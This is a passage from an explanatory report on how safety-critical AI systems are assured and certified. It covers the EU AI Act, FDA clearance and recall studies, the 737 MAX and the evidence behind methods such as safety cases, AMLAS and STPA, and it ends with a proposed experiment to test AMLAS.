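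The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, on the MAX and on other airliners, and the FAA to notify foreign regulators of the problem. It also wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, and set and enforce standards for displays that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

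The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS and the FAA required new pilot training. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can still delegate work to manufacturers' employees, but it must now approve each of them.

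### Who assesses high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act covers many industries. It calls the developer a provider and the adopting organisation a deployer. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment under EU product law. It can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes parts of critical infrastructure, education and employment.

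The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* sets out the Act's two assessment procedures. In the first, internal control, the developer checks its own quality system, design process and technical documents. In the second, the quality system and documents are examined by a notified body, which is an independent assessor approved by national authorities. The table follows the Act's 2024 assessment rules and the later change for machinery.

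| Type of AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as a safety component in the electricity supply | The developer |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote identification of people | The developer if it has fully applied suitable official standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Medical devices that already need outside assessment | A notified body, as part of the assessment under device law |
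| Aircraft and machinery | Whoever the rules for that sector specify |

So a developer may assess its own AI for the electricity supply, where an error could cause major damage. The hospital alarm would very probably need to be assessed by a notified body, because EU device law requires this for software that guides urgent treatment. Machinery is in the last row because the EU moved it to rules for its own sector in 2026, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

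A developer also has some say in whether its product counts as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that tools used only for convenience or efficiency are not safety components. A developer might therefore try to describe software that decides which patients a nurse visits first as a way to save walking time, but the amended Act treats any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. A developer can also conclude that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it does not need an outside body's agreement beforehand.

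### What the developer and the hospital each have to do

A developer of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them through design where it can. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider what training users are likely to have and the conditions they are likely to work in.

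The required risk analysis covers only risks that the developer can reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, it covers blanking the screen when readings are outdated, but not how many nurses work the night shift, so the hospital has to deal with staffing.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight in the same way. Article 14 requires the developer to build a system that people can monitor, override and stop, and to help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the adopting organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems.

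For the alarm, the developer would have to show how old the readings are, and the hospital would have to make sure that the night nurse can act on a warning. But conformity assessment covers only the requirements for the AI system, so a notified body can approve the alarm without visiting the ward. The Act does not specify how often a nurse must catch the alarm's errors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also relaxed organisations' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now have to take only measures that support staff learning.

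### The dates and the missing standards

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a notified body would assess the hospital alarm under existing device law.

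One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August. The first standard, on developers' quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

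Without the other standards, developers and notified bodies must work out for themselves what the Act's general wording requires. For example, the Act requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", so one developer might accept an alarm that misses 20% of deteriorating patients while another might insist on 10%. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which later dates don't change. The extra time is useful to assessors if the standards are published well before the duties take effect.

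The rules may change again for products such as medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, so that overlapping requirements can be limited. Developers could then avoid proving the same thing twice. But device law might cover an alarm's reliability more thoroughly than how nurses oversee it, so the Commission will have to compare the two laws requirement by requirement.

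### Clearance by similarity in the United States

In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the developer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. A developer of a new type of device can instead use the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves effort when the two are alike and the earlier one has worked well. But suppose a new ward alarm gets clearance by comparison with last year's, which got it by comparison with an older risk score. Each comparison might be reasonable, yet nobody may have tested whether nurses get help to patients sooner with any of the three.

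Public evidence of benefit to patients is scarce. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and just three to trials that mainly measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that the summaries left out. They also point out that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA has monitoring that outsiders can't see. Hospitals can't see it either, so they can't use it as evidence when deciding whether to adopt a device.

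### Recalls and missing clinical validation

If weak evidence lets faulty devices through, devices without clinical validation should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues tested this in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database. They also recorded whether the FDA's public summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on past data or a prospective trial.

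Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalled devices without reported validation had an average of 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies as for private ones, which the researchers suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly.

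These are associations and may have other explanations. Public companies may sell more units, giving users more chances to find a fault, or they may report faults more readily. A recall can also be a software correction, so a company with many recalls may be good at finding problems. The study relied on public summaries, so a device it counted as unvalidated may have had unpublished tests. It also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

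The researchers found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may come from the study's timing, because devices cleared in 2023 or 2024 had little time to be recalled more than a year after clearance. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures.

A later study found a similar pattern, but with less certainty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024.

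| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from other features, such as whether a device combined software with hardware, since those devices had far more recalls than software alone. The two analyses also cover many of the same devices, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

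In the second study, the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned use, and they affected 12 of the 43 devices. They included people not using the software as the manufacturer expected. The reports don't prove that these problems caused the recalls, but they are a good reason to include users in the evidence for clearance.

### Would an independent assessor decide better?

The case for independent assessors is that developers profit from a favourable result. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that developers gain from reaching the market quickly, while a trial costs money and might go badly. A developer's engineers may also have shared an assumption for so long that they no longer notice it. An outsider has less reason to protect the launch date, and might have asked Boeing what else would happen in the cockpit when a sensor failed.

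One argument against letting outsiders decide is that they often know too little. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and could not tell what some of the claims covered. Assessors may also be less independent than they seem. The AI Act, as worded on Springlex, usually lets a developer that needs a notified body choose any of them, so a strict one could lose customers. National authorities monitor these bodies, which should limit the problem. Finally, an assessor who is blamed for accidents but not for delays may demand too much evidence and hold back a system that would have helped patients.

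An assessor's access to information can matter as much as its independence. Suppose a developer can find 80% of the serious flaws in its alarm but corrects only half of those because the launch is near, so it removes 40% of the flaws. An outside assessor with limited access finds only 50% but insists on correcting 95% of those, which removes about 48%. The developer would do better than this assessor if it corrected 70% of what it found, which would remove 56%. But if the assessor also had the developer's full records and could find 70% of the flaws, it would remove about 67%.

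There is little direct evidence about which arrangement works better. The FDA allows accredited outside reviewers to assess some devices, and Ren and colleagues compared recalls by whether a device was eligible for outside review. Eligible devices had slightly more recalls in the raw figures (5.5% against 4.1%), but the adjusted estimate suggested they had fewer and was very uncertain. Eligibility also doesn't show who reviewed a device.

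A sensible division of responsibility would use the developer's knowledge without letting the developer choose all the evidence. For the alarm, the developer could supply its test results and explain the model, while an independent assessor chose which of the alarm's errors to show nurses in the joint test. The hospital would decide whether the results apply to its wards. Someone other than the manager who bought the alarm should sign the acceptance. The assessor also needs the right to see unfavourable results, since Boeing had its test pilot's warning years before the FAA certified the MAX.

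## Have the assurance processes themselves been shown to work?

Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance but turned out to be wrong. Following a method correctly is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to find out whether the method works. The table lists kinds of evidence that a method works, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | How someone could get it | What it leaves open |
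|---|---|---|
| Experts find the method plausible | Ask experienced assessors to comment on it | Whether anyone can use it |
| Practitioners can apply it | Have a developer use it on a real product | Whether another team would reach a different conclusion |
| Different teams reach similar results | Give several teams the same system and compare their findings | Whether they all miss the same hazard |
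| It finds hazards that other methods miss | Try several methods on the same system | Whether finding those hazards prevents harm |
| Systems assured with it have fewer accidents | Follow many systems for years, with and without it | Whether the same holds for other kinds of system |

A method doesn't have to pass these levels in order. For example, two teams using the same method might find different hazards, but both might still find more than they would have without it.

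### Why accident figures are so hard to get

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one hospital alarm in 1,000 contributes to a fatal accident each year, and that a better hazard analysis would halve that rate. Researchers would then expect 23 accidents a year among 46,000 alarms that had the better analysis, and 46 among 46,000 that did not. They would need to follow two groups of about that size for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few industries have that many similar systems.

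A fair comparison group is also hard to find. Companies that volunteer for a demanding method may already have better engineers, and few would let researchers assign their method at random. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) sketch a study in which engineers would assure aircraft software with a structured safety case, a hazard log or the usual DO-178C documents, and researchers would then count safety events over five years. Habli and his colleagues accept that the study would be expensive, and that senior managers are unlikely to pay for assuring the same system twice.

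Organisations also tend to change several things at once, often after a disaster. The 737 MAX returned to service with new software and new pilot training, and a new law followed a month later. If the aircraft never has a similar accident, nobody will be able to say how much each change contributed. Disasters are rare, so the years after one usually look better whatever the industry does.

Late responses to deteriorating patients are much more common than crashes, so a group of hospitals could compare assurance methods by counting late responses.

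### Twenty precepts and a workshop

*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities*, a July 2026 preprint, proposes 20 assurance precepts for safety-critical systems that include AI. The researchers drew on work in organisational safety from about 1980 to 2000, software assurance from about 2000 to 2020, and AI assurance since then. They found that some of the older precepts about people carry over to AI more directly from organisational safety than through software assurance. They think this may help explain why accountability and human oversight can weaken when an organisation introduces AI.

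The researchers then presented their work to a workshop of experienced assurance practitioners with varied backgrounds to test its face validity, meaning whether it looks right to people who know the field. The participants approved it and also identified critical gaps in assurance, particularly in data governance, explainability and teamwork between people and AI.

A workshop like this can also expose vague wording, or a duty that no real organisation could carry out. But because the participants comment on the precepts rather than use them to assure a system, it can't show whether two assessors would apply them in the same way, or whether following them would prevent an accident. The participants may also share a blind spot, as the engineers who relied on Fitts's list for decades seem to have done.

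### Is AMLAS "validated"?

AMLAS, York's method for learned components, is supported by more than a workshop. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance*, a page on the university's website, describes AMLAS and its companion SACE as "validated and peer-reviewed". It also says that organisations in several sectors, regulators and government use and recommend them.

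Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, are more cautious. They wrote in 2025 that published studies show "some evidence of applicability", mostly for models that learn from labelled examples, and that they were still evaluating the method through case studies. They also list open questions, including how to define precise measures for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

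Paterson and colleagues cite four applications: the sepsis dosing system and the prostate cancer tool from the section on safety cases, a satellite system that detects wildfires, and an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The wildfire team applied AMLAS in full, and built its argument around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These projects led to improvements, such as fewer sudden dose changes in the sepsis system. But a careful team might have found the same problem another way, and they describe no comparison with a different method.

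Developers of AMLAS co-wrote three of the four studies. They did not co-write the braking system study, so it is the best evidence that outsiders can follow the method. That study stresses how important it was to understand the context and to repeat stages as the team learned more.

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether AMLAS suits healthcare. The team came from NHS Digital, two health technology companies and York, whose own research programme funded the work. The team held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care.

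Both manufacturers already did part of what AMLAS requires, such as setting aside data to test the model, and were confident they could complete the first stage of AMLAS. But they judged safety mostly by accuracy figures, without using the hazards of the wider system to work out what those figures needed to be. Neither set safety requirements for its data in the way AMLAS prescribes. This suggests AMLAS would add something to current practice.

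Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is clearly useful in healthcare but needs extra guidance, which the NHS has since published. They wanted more on monitoring after deployment, and pointed out that AMLAS gives the hospital no explicit role when the product goes into use. Their review is modest evidence because the manufacturers only answered questions about AMLAS. They did not build a safety case with it, and a company that says it could follow a method may find that it can't when it tries.

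York's programme also supported 22 demonstrator projects, from mining to social care. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed them in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* and found that only one had applied a method to understand the wider work system. That project used interviews and observation to study how AI would fit into the Welsh Ambulance Service. Preston and colleagues think the sepsis project could have examined the wider system at several stages of AMLAS. So even a team that follows AMLAS may learn little about how nurses and doctors will respond to its product.

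The number of demonstrators overstates the evidence. Many of the projects developed robots, vehicles or monitoring techniques and did not test an assurance method. The sepsis study and the NHS review came out of demonstrators, and the wildfire study appears to have done so too, so counting them separately from their demonstrators would count the same work twice.

AMLAS is therefore "validated" only in the sense that people have tried it and found it workable. A hospital that takes the word to mean that AMLAS reliably exposes dangerous flaws would be assuming more than its developers claim in their paper.

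### The Nimrod and the value of safety cases

Safety cases have a much longer record, including a notorious failure. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet in the years before the accident. Preparing it was a good opportunity to notice that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct, but the danger was missed.

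Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, accepted the result.

The Nimrod case shows that a finished safety case can reassure three organisations even when much of the analysis is missing. One bad example isn't enough to conclude that safety cases are worse than the alternatives, since people who had already decided that the aircraft was safe might have filled in a hazard log just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more focused on risk.

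A flawed safety argument does the most damage when an assessor accepts it. In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues drew up a list of common fallacies in safety arguments, partly from a survey of real ones. Their work shows that bad reasoning gets into real safety cases, but not how often assessors catch it.

The 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case is more encouraging, since the outside reviewers found serious gaps. But they spent nearly 80 working days between them on a case with two main premises, and a regulator with a queue of products could seldom spend that long. Nobody knows how many flaws they missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many the assessors find.

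The evidence for the overall value of safety cases is also weak, even in the judgement of Habli and colleagues, who have spent much of their careers developing them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of assurance cases from a range of fields for NASA and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In a later report, the same team investigated whether such cases work. Habli and colleagues point out that its findings came entirely from published literature and from interviews in which people described their own experience. Habli and colleagues also regard accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

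Still, practitioners who use safety cases are often positive about them. Habli and colleagues suggest that preparing a case may help because it makes engineers understand their system better. If so, software that writes the argument for them could remove much of the benefit. They also point out that hardly any safety activity has been proven worth its cost, so it is more useful to ask whether, and where, safety cases do better than the alternatives. One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for the wheel brakes of a conventional airliner but reduces accidents for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If they are right, safety cases should be most useful for AI, but nobody has yet run the study they describe.

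### STPA against the older methods

STPA has been through more direct comparisons, and Leveson and Thomas say there are many. In one, Leveson's team analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the standard aviation process had missed, especially ones involving software and people. A test by outsiders is more convincing, because a method's developers know it better than anyone else and want it to do well.

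*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared three techniques using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Most were master's students, and few knew much about safety analysis. They were divided at random into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, failure mode analysis and fault trees in turn, on a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Across the three groups, each technique was used once on each system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

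| Average result | STPA | Failure mode analysis | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took longest, but on these averages it still produced about 10% more requirements per hour than failure mode analysis and 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more requirements with extra time. The students' ratings showed no significant difference in how easy the three techniques were to use or understand.

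The result is less decisive than it looks. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison depends on nine lists rather than 21 people. The percentages in the first row are shares of everything the three techniques produced and add up to 100%, so they don't show how far the lists overlapped or how many requirements only STPA found. There was no independent list of what the students should have found, so a hazard that every group missed would not affect the scores. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from Leveson's classification, which may have favoured STPA. Because the task was to write software requirements, the experiment provides little evidence of how well STPA finds problems with staffing or nurses' workload.

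In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. Participants tried four risk assessment methods on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal mining and remotely operated processing plants. No single method was effective for all three. Participants found a traditional hazard review the most useful for identifying threats, but gave the highest overall rating to SAfER, a method that examines the different strategies people might use to do a task. Hassall and colleagues considered STPA the most useful for finding gaps in the design of a control system.

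The conditions didn't favour STPA. The programme allowed 75 minutes for each method and put STPA last, in mid-afternoon, when participants had already discussed the same hazards three times. The ratings also measure what people thought of each method, and people can be wrong about what helps them. Still, many companies would give a new method only about a day, so the result is a warning about how STPA might fare in practice.

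Researchers can also score a method against a benchmark, an analysis they treat as the right answer. McCormack and colleagues did this in their small comparison, where STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. When Dallat and colleagues tested a related method, experts looked again at the participants' false alarms and concluded that some might be credible risks. A method could therefore lose marks for finding a real hazard that was missing from the benchmark. Participants in that study also did poorly on their own.

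Some experimental evidence therefore suggests that STPA finds more than the older methods. There is much less reason to expect two analysts to find the same things, which is another reason to combine several people's analyses.

### Where each process stands

The table lists the strongest kind of evidence so far for each main process. The placements are judgements, and most of the evidence comes from people who helped develop the process.

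| Process | Strongest evidence so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 precepts | Experts find it plausible | One workshop with practitioners |
| EASA's learning assurance | Experts find it plausible | Worked examples, with no rules in force yet |
| Human Readiness Levels | Practitioners can apply it | A working group tried the scale on past projects |
| AMLAS | Practitioners can apply it | Four published applications, three of them involving its developers |
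| Safety cases | Practitioners can apply it | Decades of use, but mostly anecdotal reports of benefit |
| Integrated system validation | Practitioners can apply it | Use in reactor licensing, and a test at Duke Energy that found problems worth fixing |
| STPA | It finds hazards that other methods miss (tentative) | One small controlled experiment and several weaker comparisons |
| Joint activity testing | It finds hazards that other methods miss | The nurse experiment, which revealed harm that a test of the AI alone could not |
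| Local validation | It finds hazards that other methods miss | The silent trial of the kidney model and Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model |

There is no good evidence that any of these processes reduces accidents. Joint activity testing and local validation do fairly well because they measure how people or software behave, which makes failures easy to see. It is harder to tell whether an argument or a list of hazards is incomplete.

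### A study that could move AMLAS up

AMLAS would be a good candidate for a stronger test, because researchers could run one without waiting for accidents. They could recruit 24 teams, each pairing a machine-learning engineer with a safety specialist, and give every team the model, data and design records for the same ward alarm, along with a description of the ward. Beforehand, people who had no part in developing AMLAS would plant 20 flaws in this material. The flaws could come from real cases. For example, the training records might come almost entirely from men, or the model might score well because it recognises patients whom doctors already suspect of being ill.

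Half the teams, chosen at random, would use AMLAS, and the others would use their normal procedures for complying with the English standard DCB0129. Every team would get two days of training in its method and five days to do the work, so that extra time couldn't explain a better result from AMLAS. Someone would then copy each team's findings into a plain list, because assessors would otherwise recognise an AMLAS argument. The assessors would count the planted flaws on each list and judge whether any other problems the team reported were real.

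If the teams using their normal procedures found 8 of the 20 flaws on average and the AMLAS teams found 12, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 flaws. The study would therefore detect the four-flaw advantage, but it would be too small to detect an advantage of one flaw. The teams' five days would add up to 240 working days, a little more than a year's work for one person. If AMLAS did clearly better, it would move up to the level of finding hazards that other methods miss, at least for the kinds of flaw planted in the study.

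The same data would show how much the teams agree. If two AMLAS teams each found 12 of the 20 flaws at random, they would have about seven in common (12 × 12 / 20). Some flaws are easier to spot than others, which would raise that number, so the researchers should check whether AMLAS teams agree more than teams using their normal procedures do. Low agreement would be a reason to use more than one team. If three teams each missed 40% of the flaws independently, together they would miss about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).
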